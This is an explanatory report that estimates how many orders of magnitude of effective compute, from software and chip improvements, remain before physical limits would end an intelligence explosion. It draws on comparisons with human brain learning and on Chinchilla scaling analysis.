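# How Far Effective Compute Can Grow Before Hardware Limits End an Intelligence Explosion

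## What is being estimated, and in what units

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still.

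Real machines have limits, so nobody expects their progress to go to infinity as it does in simple mathematical models of an intelligence explosion. Any given task requires some minimum amount of computation, and a chip can perform only so many operations per unit of energy. One can try to estimate how far the AI that starts an explosion is from those limits. A greater distance means more total progress. It also means a higher top speed, because an accelerating process gets faster the longer it runs.

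### Operations, factors of ten and effective compute

The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. An AI system's training compute is the number of operations used to train it. This is calculated by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran, and the average fraction of top speed they reached. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives the example of a training run that took 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, a chip with a top speed of 125 trillion operations a second. At 30% of top speed, with 86,400 seconds in a day, that comes to about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

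Numbers of this size are easier to express in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, two are a factor of a hundred, and 13 are a factor of ten trillion. A doubling is about 0.3 OOMs, so ten doublings are roughly three OOMs.

Counting operations leaves out software, which determines how much a system learns from each operation. "Software" here means everything that improves AI other than more or better chips: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning, tools, and ways of using extra computation when a finished model runs. Researchers use effective compute to put chips and software on one scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual definition, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. The gain is how many times as much computation the old software would have needed to reach the same ability.

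Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. Some years later it has the same number of chips, but each is 10 times better, and its software is 100 times more efficient. A training run of the same length now uses 10²⁶ FLOP of physical computation. Measured against the old software, it is worth 10²⁸:

10 (chips) × 100 (software) = 1,000

1 OOM + 2 OOMs = 3 OOMs

Gains in software and chips multiply, so their orders of magnitude (OOMs) add. One can therefore estimate the room for better software and better chips separately, in OOMs, and then sum the two estimates.

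Past growth can be added up in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an earlier analysis of hundreds of language models, which estimated that the past ten years brought 7 OOMs of growth in raw computation and more than 4 OOMs from better algorithms. Together that is at least 11 OOMs, a factor of a hundred billion. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use yearly gains of 4.5-fold from training compute, threefold from training algorithms and, on an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic, another threefold from improvements made after the main training run. In OOMs that is 0.65 + 0.48 + 0.48, or about 1.6 a year.

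The software part of such sums is much less certain than the hardware part. The Epoch AI article estimates software progress at around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports a far smaller figure from experiments. Patel and Han trained small models on the public data and methods of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from the models themselves. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.6 OOMs. This figure is probably low for the best current systems, because the runs were small, used no company's private methods, and left out everything after pretraining (the first and longest phase of training).

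Recent rates may also be out of date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at how well 13 OpenAI models predict code that they did not see in training. The error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A faster rate means AI could reach the same limits sooner, and it uses up some of the room for growth before an explosion has begun.

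Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* offers a guess about what each OOM of effective compute would add to AI that already matches top human experts. One OOM might allow three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast, and raise skill by about as much as moving from 20th best in a profession to best. The author calls the post speculative, and the gain could be split differently among copies, speed and skill. Still, the guess helps show that even 3 OOMs would be a large change.

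Effective compute is an imperfect unit, and its weaknesses get worse over many OOMs. One weakness is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The small model needs much less computation to reach a given level, which looks like a software gain, but as the Epoch AI article points out, the technique doesn't let a company go beyond the level of its largest model. Some algorithms also give a bigger advantage the more computation goes into training, so their "efficiency gain" has no single value. MacAskill and Moorhouse caution that computation and algorithms complement each other, so it is unsafe to project performance from gains in only one of them over many OOMs. Ten OOMs of software gains on today's chips may not improve performance as much as ten OOMs of hardware gains with today's software, or may improve it more, although the unit treats them as equal.

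### Three feedback loops and three kinds of explosion

Better software is only one of the things that AI could work on. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, distinguish three loops through which AI could improve AI:

- In the software loop, AI does the research and engineering now done by the staff of AI companies. It finds better algorithms and data, which make better AI, which goes back to work on algorithms and data.
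- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them). The same factories then turn out better chips.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips. They mine the materials and build and run the factories, so this loop needs physical work as well as thought.

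Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the software loop first, then chip research, then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can see directly how their own staff work and generate the data needed to automate it. Chip research relies more on specialised knowledge passed from master to apprentice, and its experiments must be done physically. Chip production requires advanced robotics, where AI has progressed relatively slowly.

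Since the earlier loops keep running when later ones start, three combinations are plausible. If the software loop can drive rapid, accelerating progress by itself, it produces a software intelligence explosion. If that progress takes software and chip technology together, Davidson and colleagues call it an AI-technology explosion, and if it takes all three loops, a full-stack explosion. The last two remain possible even if the software loop is too weak alone, because software progress could still contribute to an explosion once AI was also designing better chips.

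### Why the estimate begins with a fixed stock of chips

Estimates of how far software can improve usually assume that the stock of chips stays fixed, because new software can be put to use much sooner than new hardware. A new training method can go into the next training run, which takes about three months for a leading model, and fine-tuning an existing model can take only days or weeks. Factories need many months to adopt a new chip technology and make enough chips to matter, and new factories take years to build. So even if AI took over software research and chip research on the same day, software could go through several rounds of improvement before the first better chips arrived.

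A software gain also applies to chips that a company already owns. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which the computation needed for a given model falls threefold a year, so a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. Getting the same gain from hardware requires buying more of it. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, and a thousandfold increase in computation would probably cost at least a thousand times more. As Tillman and Davidson discuss in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), an explosion that needed no such purchases would be faster and harder to govern.

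The stock of chips will keep growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year, or 0.7 OOMs. Whether one can ignore this growth depends on how fast software improves. The Redwood Research author's median guess is that software would gain about 6 OOMs in the first year after AI takes over AI research, if the company went as fast as possible. New chips would then add only about a tenth of the year's progress, so leaving them out would matter little. But the Epoch AI article on software progress gives only about a 15% chance to something like 5 OOMs in a year. If 6 OOMs of software progress took ten years, chips growing at the recent rate would add 7, and a calculation with a fixed stock would miss more than half of the total progress.

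### A limit and a slowdown

A hard limit is a point beyond which no further gain is possible, regardless of resources. In a slowdown, further gains are possible, but each takes more resources than the last. A slowdown can halt progress in practice while most of the possible gains are still to be made.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the photocopier as an example of a feedback loop that ended almost at once. The Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, went on sale in 1959 and saved researchers some trips to the library. Xerox's own engineers could presumably work a little faster too, including on the next copier. The loop ended because a better copier did very little for research on copiers, while photocopiers were still far from any physical limit.

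AI that can do research is a much stronger case, but the same thing could happen to it. If software has 10 OOMs of room for improvement, the first OOM takes a month, and each further one takes twice as long as the one before, then the first five arrive within 31 months, but the tenth alone takes more than 42 years. Someone who knew only the limit would expect an enormous explosion, but the burst of progress would fade within a few years.

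Researchers still disagree about whether AI research would slow down in this way or speed up. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for the research centre GovAI, Tadepalli (2026) modelled AI progress with computation and human labour held fixed, and found a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. Davidson reviewed newer evidence in *Updates from METR report* (2026) and moved moderately towards expecting acceleration, but concluded that it "still could go either way".

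A limit is an upper bound on progress. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) write in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that progress could slow long before that point because of diminishing returns or regulation, and that they study limits partly because limits are easier to analyse. In one scenario from their later essay, a software explosion slows after about 3 OOMs. MacAskill and Moorhouse still think the limit helps predict the likely outcome. If someone has no idea where progress will stall, and treats every point up to the limit as equally likely, then on average it stalls halfway there, and doubling the distance to the limit doubles the expected progress. This no longer holds if there is evidence that returns fall off early, which would put the expected stopping point well below halfway.

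### The headline estimate and its steps

Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could add about 12 to 13 OOMs of effective compute before reaching its limit, and that better chips could add about 6 more. Their February 2025 research note gives 13 for software, while their March essay gives 13 in its summary and 12 in its main text. This difference is small compared with the note's own range for software, which is 9 to 17. Making more chips could add another 5 or so OOMs using solar energy collected on Earth, but this matters only for a full-stack explosion.

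They compare the software gain to about four jumps in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the gain from chips to about two more, assuming effective compute keeps raising ability at the recent rate. That fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate that effective training compute grew by 5 to 6 OOMs over the two jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

The authors call the February text a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The essay describes its figures as "very rough". Davidson later made a related estimate with Tom Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. In an online discussion of that paper, one of its authors described its figures for the limits as "especially speculative". They came from asking various people how far efficiency could rise above the brain's level and having others review the answers.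 The same author accepted that the true uncertainty is far wider than the range in the paper's simulations.

The first step in making or checking the estimate is to compare the computation needed to train an AI that could replace human researchers with the computation a human brain performs while growing up. The second is to judge how far software could go beyond the brain, and to check how much of that gain a company could reach without more chips. The third is to take the number of operations chips perform per joule today and ask how far present transistor technology could raise it, and then how far thermodynamics would allow any technology to raise it. The last is to model research effort and its returns, in order to estimate the size of the explosion from the room for growth in effective compute and to see what happens if software gains run out while chips can still improve.

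## Measuring the gap between AI training and human learning

A person can learn to do AI research with about 30 years of brain activity. AI companies already use roughly a thousand times as much computation to train their largest models. This ratio is the first half of the software estimate. Human learning shows that such efficiency is possible, and software that matched it would get far more out of the same chips.

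### How much computation a human upbringing takes

The usual figure for human lifetime learning is 10²⁴ FLOP. It comes from multiplying the brain's estimated speed by the time a person spends learning:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds. Counting only 20 years would lower the total by less than 0.2 OOMs, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the brain's speed.

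The figure for speed comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods:

- The first counts the brain's own signals. Brain cells send electrical pulses, called spikes, through connections called synapses. Carlsmith put the traffic at 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second. At 1 to 100 operations for each, that gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.
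- The second takes a part of the nervous system whose job computers can already do, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain.
- The third uses the brain's energy supply and the physics of heat to set a ceiling.
- The fourth compares how much information moves around inside brains and computers. One very preliminary version gave 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and another gave 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

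Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. These estimates assume the computer has the right software, which Carlsmith warned may be very hard to create.

Some people think the figure is too high. The essay *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* argues that the brain's synapses together carry at most 10¹⁴ spikes per second, and treats 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about the speed of a single gaming graphics card, as a very conservative upper bound for human-level AI. One reader accepted the spike count but objected that the brain's operations are highly sparse, meaning few synapses are active at any moment, and that graphics chips run neural circuits in a fundamentally different way.

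A faster brain means a more expensive education, and so a smaller gap between AI and people:

| Brain speed (FLOP per second) | Lifetime learning (FLOP) | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 1 OOM larger |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | none |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2 OOMs smaller |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 6 OOMs smaller |

In the last row, human learning would take more computation than any AI training run to date. The gap would be negative, so the brain would no longer be evidence that software has room to improve.

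### Choosing the AI system to compare

The other half of the comparison is the computation needed to train the AI that starts the explosion. The comparison holds ability fixed, so a larger training run means a wider gap, even though larger runs produce better models. An AI that needed 10²⁹ FLOP to learn what a person learns with 10²⁴ is less efficient than one that needed 10²⁷.

In their February 2025 research note, Davidson and colleagues used GPT-6, which did not yet exist, for the AI side of the comparison. They assumed that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. MacAskill and Moorhouse put training compute at 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, an increase of about 4 OOMs. Another 4 OOMs gives roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which Davidson and colleagues rounded to 10²⁹. This is 5 OOMs more than the human figure.

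MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same calculation to support the claim that language models learn "very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans". They write this in the present tense, but the number is for a hypothetical GPT-6. GPT-4's training run was only about 20 times the human figure, and GPT-4 could not do a human researcher's job.

In their August 2025 paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden started instead from the first system that fully automates AI research, which they call ASARA. They define it as AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They assumed that training it would take 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of what they thought the biggest AI company could manage by the end of the decade. This gives a gap of 4 OOMs. Because the size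 of the training run and the brain's speed are both uncertain, they widened the estimate to 2 to 6 OOMs.

Both starting points were plausible for around 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that the 1 to 5 gigawatt data centre sites then under discussion for 2030 could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁹ FLOP much sooner would take an extraordinary effort. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculated that a US national project could complete a 100-day training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if it spent $244 billion a year for three years, with each year's spending taking about the same share of the economy as the Apollo programme did at its peak.

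### The same subtraction with the training runs of 2026

AI companies now rarely publish their training compute, so current figures are outside estimates. In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as having the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 3 was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud are newer and probably larger. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed about 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos, based on Anthropic's total supply of chips. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* reaches a similar figure for both models by assuming a 300-megawatt site, which could power about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision now common in training. Running them for three months at 40% of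 top speed gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos, notes that 10²⁷ is roughly in line with the long-term trend, but it found no reliable estimates for recent models.

The subtraction then gives:

| Training run | FLOP | Gap to human learning |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 OOMs |
| Mythos and Spud | about 10²⁷ | 3 OOMs |
| August 2025 assumption | 10²⁸ | 4 OOMs |
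| February 2025 assumption | 10²⁹ | 5 OOMs |

The first two rows would apply to an intelligence explosion only if models of that size could fully automate AI research. If full automation takes a larger model, the gap will be wider. At Epoch AI's growth rate of about fivefold a year, training compute increases by one OOM every 17 months. Training runs would grow from 10²⁷ in spring 2026 to 10²⁸ in the second half of 2027 and 10²⁹ in early 2029.

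Data centre construction fits the first of these dates. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, expected one Microsoft site to be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take a little over two months and a run of 10²⁹ FLOP about 21 months. Lee assumed 16-bit arithmetic. The faster 8-bit arithmetic used in the estimate for Mythos would roughly halve both times.

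The extrapolation to GPT-6 has held up less well. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT releases were each about 100 times larger than the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-5 instead used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to market pressure to release quickly and to a shift towards the later stages of training, which OpenAI had not yet learned to scale up. OpenAI has since reached version 6.2, but the 10²⁹ FLOP run that the trend implied for GPT-6 would have occupied the largest data centre of 2026 for years.

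So 10²⁹ now looks too high unless full automation is more than two years away. If it comes sooner, 3 to 4 OOMs is a better central estimate of the gap than 5, and is still well inside Davidson and Houlden's range.

### Why the total is 12 in one place and 13 in another

Matching human learning efficiency would achieve only part of the possible improvement in software, because software could also learn more efficiently than the brain. Davidson and colleagues give different estimates of the total possible improvement in different places, mainly because they use different figures for how far software could surpass the brain.

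The February note adds 4 to 12 OOMs for gains beyond the brain to the gap of 5, for a total of 9 to 17 with a midpoint of 13. The main text of the March essay adds about 7 to the same gap and gets 12. The two totals differ by one OOM because the midpoint of the February range for gains beyond the brain is 8 rather than 7. In the August paper, Davidson and Houlden start from a gap of 4 and use a range of 4 to 10 for gains beyond the brain, with a midpoint of 7.

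| Version | Gap to human learning | Beyond the brain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 note | 5 | 8 (4 to 12) | 13 |
| March 2025 essay, main text | 5 | about 7 | 12 |
| August 2025 paper | 4 (2 to 6) | 7 (4 to 10) | 11 (6 to 16) |
| August method with a run of 10²⁷ FLOP | 3 | 7 (4 to 10) | 10 |

Replacing the hypothetical GPT-6 with the largest models of 2026 therefore reduces the gap by 2 OOMs. With the August paper's lower figure for gains beyond the brain, the total falls from 13 OOMs to 10. This thousandfold difference in effective compute is still smaller than the uncertainty in either part.

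### If AI does more or less work per operation

Davidson and Houlden assume that each operation the trained AI performs is as useful for AI research as an operation in a human expert's brain. Otherwise, the compute used to train the AI would not be comparable to the compute a human uses to learn, because the AI might have needed little compute to train but a great deal to run, or the reverse.

They chose this assumption because it fits their definition of ASARA. A company that trained a model with 10²⁸ FLOP in about four months would have chips performing 10²¹ operations a second. If each human-equivalent needed 10¹⁵ operations a second, together those chips could run the model as a million human-equivalents. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that is 1,000 per researcher, close to the 30 × 30 = 900 in the definition.

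Suppose instead that the AI needs ten times as much computation as a brain to do the same work. A fair comparison then has to include the extra training that would bring its run-time computation down to the brain's level. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment on a simple board game in which ten times as much training computation made up for a roughly 15-fold cut in run-time computation. At that rate, a tenfold cut at run time takes about seven times as much training, or 0.85 OOMs, so the gap would grow from 4 OOMs to nearly 5. If the AI needed only a tenth of the brain's computation, the gap would shrink to a little over 3 OOMs. These adjustments are rough, because the rate may be different for language models.

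This also means that an error in the estimate of the brain's speed can shift the gap by almost twice as many OOMs as the error itself. Suppose the brain really performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, while the AI still does an expert's work with 10¹⁵. Human learning then takes 10²⁵ FLOP, which cuts the gap from 4 OOMs to 3. The AI also runs on a tenth of the brain's compute, which cuts the gap further, to about 2.

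### If evolution's work counts as training

The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP covers one person's lifetime, but a newborn's brain is already the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. An AI model starts training from random numbers. If evolution did part of the brain's learning in advance, the comparison overstates how efficiently people learn.

Each tenfold increase in the estimate for human learning shrinks the gap by one OOM. If inherited knowledge were worth 100 lifetimes of learning, a gap of 4 OOMs would fall to 2, and if it were worth 10,000 lifetimes, the gap would disappear.

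The main reason to leave evolution out is that a genome can pass on only a limited amount of knowledge. Davidson and Houlden note that the human genome holds at most about 10⁹ bits, while the brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses. The genome can't specify the strength of each synapse, so most of what an expert knows has to come from experience. On this view, evolution is more like the research that goes into designing a learning algorithm than like a training run.

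The AI figure also leaves out the computation used for research. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final training run was smaller. OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Anyone who counts evolution as part of human learning should also count these experiments, and the earlier ones they built on, as part of AI training.

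Leaving evolution out is reasonable when measuring how efficient learning can be. But the resulting measure is little help in estimating how hard it would be to find an algorithm as good as the brain's, which evolution found only after a very long search.

### If software improves before full automation

Software gains made before AI takes over AI research use up part of the room for improvement, so a forecast that ignores them can overestimate the gap. If better software let a company reach full automation with 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁸, the gap at the start of the explosion would be 2 OOMs instead of 4. Someone who knew how much computation it had taken to train the first fully automating system would not need to correct for this, because that figure would already reflect the earlier gains.

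Large gains of this kind are already happening. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading model with public weights, using about 50 times less computation, a gain of 1.7 OOMs. The field as a whole may not have moved as far, since the largest companies may already have had similar methods and kept them private.

The recent fall in OpenAI's prediction error is harder to interpret because better software is only one possible cause. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham place the start of the acceleration in February 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one observer who thinks that gains in compute efficiency, more than extra computation, account for a very large part of the speed-up in AI research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) instead suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining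 for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once while catching up on computation. If so, part of the fall is due to chips, and the rest may not be repeated. The measure also misses some software gains. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

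Davidson and Houlden tried to allow for earlier gains. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson explained that they had somewhat lowered the paper's main estimates of the returns to research and the distance to the limits for this reason. The paper also has a version of the model that starts before full automation and lets AI's contribution to research grow gradually. That version removes these adjustments and raises the distance to the limits from 6–16 OOMs to 9–19.

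The 3-OOM difference is their allowance for software progress on the way to full automation. If that progress were 5 OOMs instead, 4 to 14 OOMs would remain when the explosion began, and the midpoint would fall from 11 to 9.

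## Estimating how far software could go beyond the human brain

Software could surpass human learning because people learn from whatever they happen to experience, and because evolution could only produce brains made of living cells that fit inside a skull. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden list seven ways software could do better. They give a low and a high guess for each, then multiply the guesses to estimate how far software could improve beyond human learning before reaching the limit.

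### Seven ways to do better than a human learner

Three of the improvements concern data, which the brain gets very little of for its size. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but, at one data point per second, takes in only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years. Language models learn most efficiently with many more data points than adjustable connections. Davidson and Houlden therefore guess that a brain with enough data would learn 10 to 100,000 times as efficiently.

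Little of what people take in is relevant to AI research. An expert spends at most eight hours a day on focused learning in the field, while an AI could spend all 24, which gives a factor of 3. Experts also spend some of their learning time on subjects such as poetry and history, so the factor could be 10.

Even relevant learning material is usually far from ideal. People learn much faster when an outstanding communicator has carefully organised and presented a subject. AI could prepare even better material, including demonstrations of work that no human could do. The guess for the gain from better material is a factor of 3 to 300.

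The other improvements concern the brain itself and the way people work together. Signals in the brain travel slowly, and a synapse can adjust only in response to nearby activity, whereas the usual training method for AI adjusts every connection according to its effect on the final error. Language models can also reuse the same connection strengths in many parts of the network, which a brain can't do. Software has its own constraints, such as the time chips need to fetch data from memory, and it can't evolve together with its hardware as the brain did. Davidson and Houlden guess that escaping the brain's physical constraints is worth a factor of 3 to 100.

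People also differ a great deal in ability. Combining all the best mutations might raise intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. The authors roughly calculate that doubling the computation in a human upbringing would add about 30 points. A gain of 100 points would then take a little over three doublings, or a factor of 10. They give a range of 3 to 10 for this factor.

Evolution searches blindly and doesn't always find the best design. For example, giraffes have a nerve that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it began. The brain's learning rule also has to fit into the genome, whereas AI could write a much longer rule, or put knowledge directly into a system without any learning. The authors guess that overcoming these limits would give a 3- to 30-fold gain.

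People coordinate through language, which is slow and imprecise. Copies of an AI could pass their internal states to one another directly, which might make large teams 3 to 10 times as capable.

### Multiplying the guesses

| Improvement | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 10 | 100,000 |
| More relevant data | 3 | 10 |
| Better data | 3 | 300 |
| Escape from the brain's physical constraints | 3 | 100 |
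| The best of human variation | 3 | 10 |
| A better learning rule | 3 | 30 |
| Better coordination | 3 | 10 |
| Product | 7,290 | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Product in OOMs | 3.9 | 14.0 |

Davidson and Houlden round this to a range of 4 to 14 OOMs, then lower the top to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and because some gains may appear under more than one heading. For example, a training method that adjusts every connection at once escapes a physical constraint and is also a better learning rule.

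Double counting would also lower the bottom of the range, but the published range still starts at 4 OOMs. Another reason to lower the top is that multiplying all the high guesses assumes every factor turns out at its best. If the seven factors are instead independent, and every value within a factor's range is equally likely on a scale of OOMs, the product has a 90% chance of falling between about 6.5 and 11 OOMs, with a midpoint of 9. A top of 10 looks reasonable on this calculation, but the published range's midpoint of 7 looks low unless double counting accounts for about 2 OOMs.

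Adding the gap of 2 to 6 OOMs between AI and human learning gives the total of 6 to 16 OOMs. Davidson and colleagues estimate that effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this would be 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. The total covers only training efficiency, and they expect other kinds of software improvement to add somewhat more.

### How the brain's shortage of data becomes 4.5 OOMs

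More data is by far the largest factor, and its range is based on the Chinchilla rule for language models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 44 million to 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They found that a given amount of computation produced the best results at about 20 tokens per parameter, so parameters and data should grow together as computation increases. The rule is named after Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model they built this way.

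They also fitted an equation for a model's prediction error, which *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate their results, reports as:

error = 1.6934 + 406.4 / N^0.3392 + 410.7 / D^0.2849

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The first term is the error that remains however large the model and its data become. The other two terms are avoidable error, which shrinks as N and D grow.

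If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counts as a parameter and each of its 10⁹ data points as a token, the size term is 0.007 and the data term is 1.12. Nearly all the avoidable error, 1.13 in total, comes from the lack of data. A network with about 350 million parameters would have the same error if it learned from about 8 billion tokens.

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. For the brain this gives 6 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 10²⁴ researchers estimate from the brain's speed. For the small network it gives 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 35,000 times less, or 4.5 OOMs. Tamay Besiroglu got the same figure when he wrote code to calculate the gain for Davidson and Houlden, who had first read a gain of more than 5 OOMs off a chart.

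The weakest input is the one data point per second. A second of sight and sound could contain one useful data point or many, and the gain falls quickly as the number rises:

| Data points per second | Cheapest training run with the same error (FLOP) | Gain over a human upbringing of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 4.8 OOMs |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2.9 OOMs |
| 100 | 7.4 × 10²² | 1.1 OOMs |

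The first row gives 4.8 instead of 4.5 because 10²⁴ is slightly more than 6 × 10²³. At 1,000 data points per second, the gain disappears. The number of synapses hardly matters, since a tenth as many would change the minimum compute for a run by only about 5%.

### How well the rule has held up

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter has held up in several checks. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original work's parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%. They repeated the analysis with three sets of counts and got a ratio of about 20 each time. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a lower optimum of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on other data, and this ratio stayed steady as the training runs grew.

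Companies often depart from the rule on purpose. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta trained its LLaMA-3 8B model on about 1,900 tokens per parameter because a small model with a lot of training is cheaper to run for many users. The best ratio depends on which costs a company wants to keep down.

None of this matters much for the brain, which has 0.00001 data points per synapse, two million times below a ratio of 20 and one million times below a ratio of 10. The bigger problem is that the equation is being extrapolated far beyond the experiments it is based on. The brain has about 6,000 times as many connections as the largest of the 400 models, and a fifth as much data as the smallest training set. Even the largest model trained on the smallest training set would have had 0.3 tokens per parameter, 30,000 times the brain's ratio.

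The equation is also least accurate in lopsided cases. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with hundreds of training runs at Meta and elsewhere. The equation was accurate in the middle of the range, but its errors grew to several percent where model size and data were most out of balance. It treats size and data as independent, whereas in the experiments, increasing both together helped more than increasing either alone. *Skaling* adds one number to the equation to allow for this. At the scale of the largest training runs, the best ratio of model size to data under the new version differs from the original's by a factor of 100.

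### Can a rule for language models apply to brains?

Taken literally, the calculation implies that the brain is equivalent to a network that would take about a hundredth of GPT-2's computation to train. This is absurd, because even GPT-2 could not do a person's work. At most, the relative gain carries over from language models to brains, not the absolute numbers.

The brain's size is also hard to explain under the equation. With 10⁹ data points, increasing a network's synapses 10,000-fold, from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴, would lower its avoidable error by only 12%, from 1.29 to 1.13. Synapses use energy, so evolution would probably not have kept so many for so small a benefit. More likely, a synapse is not much like a parameter, or a second of experience contains more than one token's worth of data.

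*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) gives a simplified scaling law in which the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (c_D / c_N)³, where c_D measures how much a shortage of data raises the error and c_N how much a shortage of parameters does. A ratio of 20 requires c_D / c_N to be about 2.7. For the brain's proportions to be ideal, c_D / c_N would have to be about 0.02. Relative to a shortage of parameters, a shortage of data would then raise the brain's error about 126 times less than it raises a language model's. Some of this large difference may be real, since people manage with far less data than language models do.

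Davidson and Houlden accept that the best ratio for a brain could be completely different, but they still think it very plausible that the brain has too little data, because no animal lives long enough to learn for thousands of years. This seems right, since people would still get 2,000 times too little data even if the ideal ratio for a brain were a thousand times lower than for a language model. So there is a good case that more data would help, but not for any particular size of gain. The 100,000 figure is better read as the result of applying the language-model rule without any correction.

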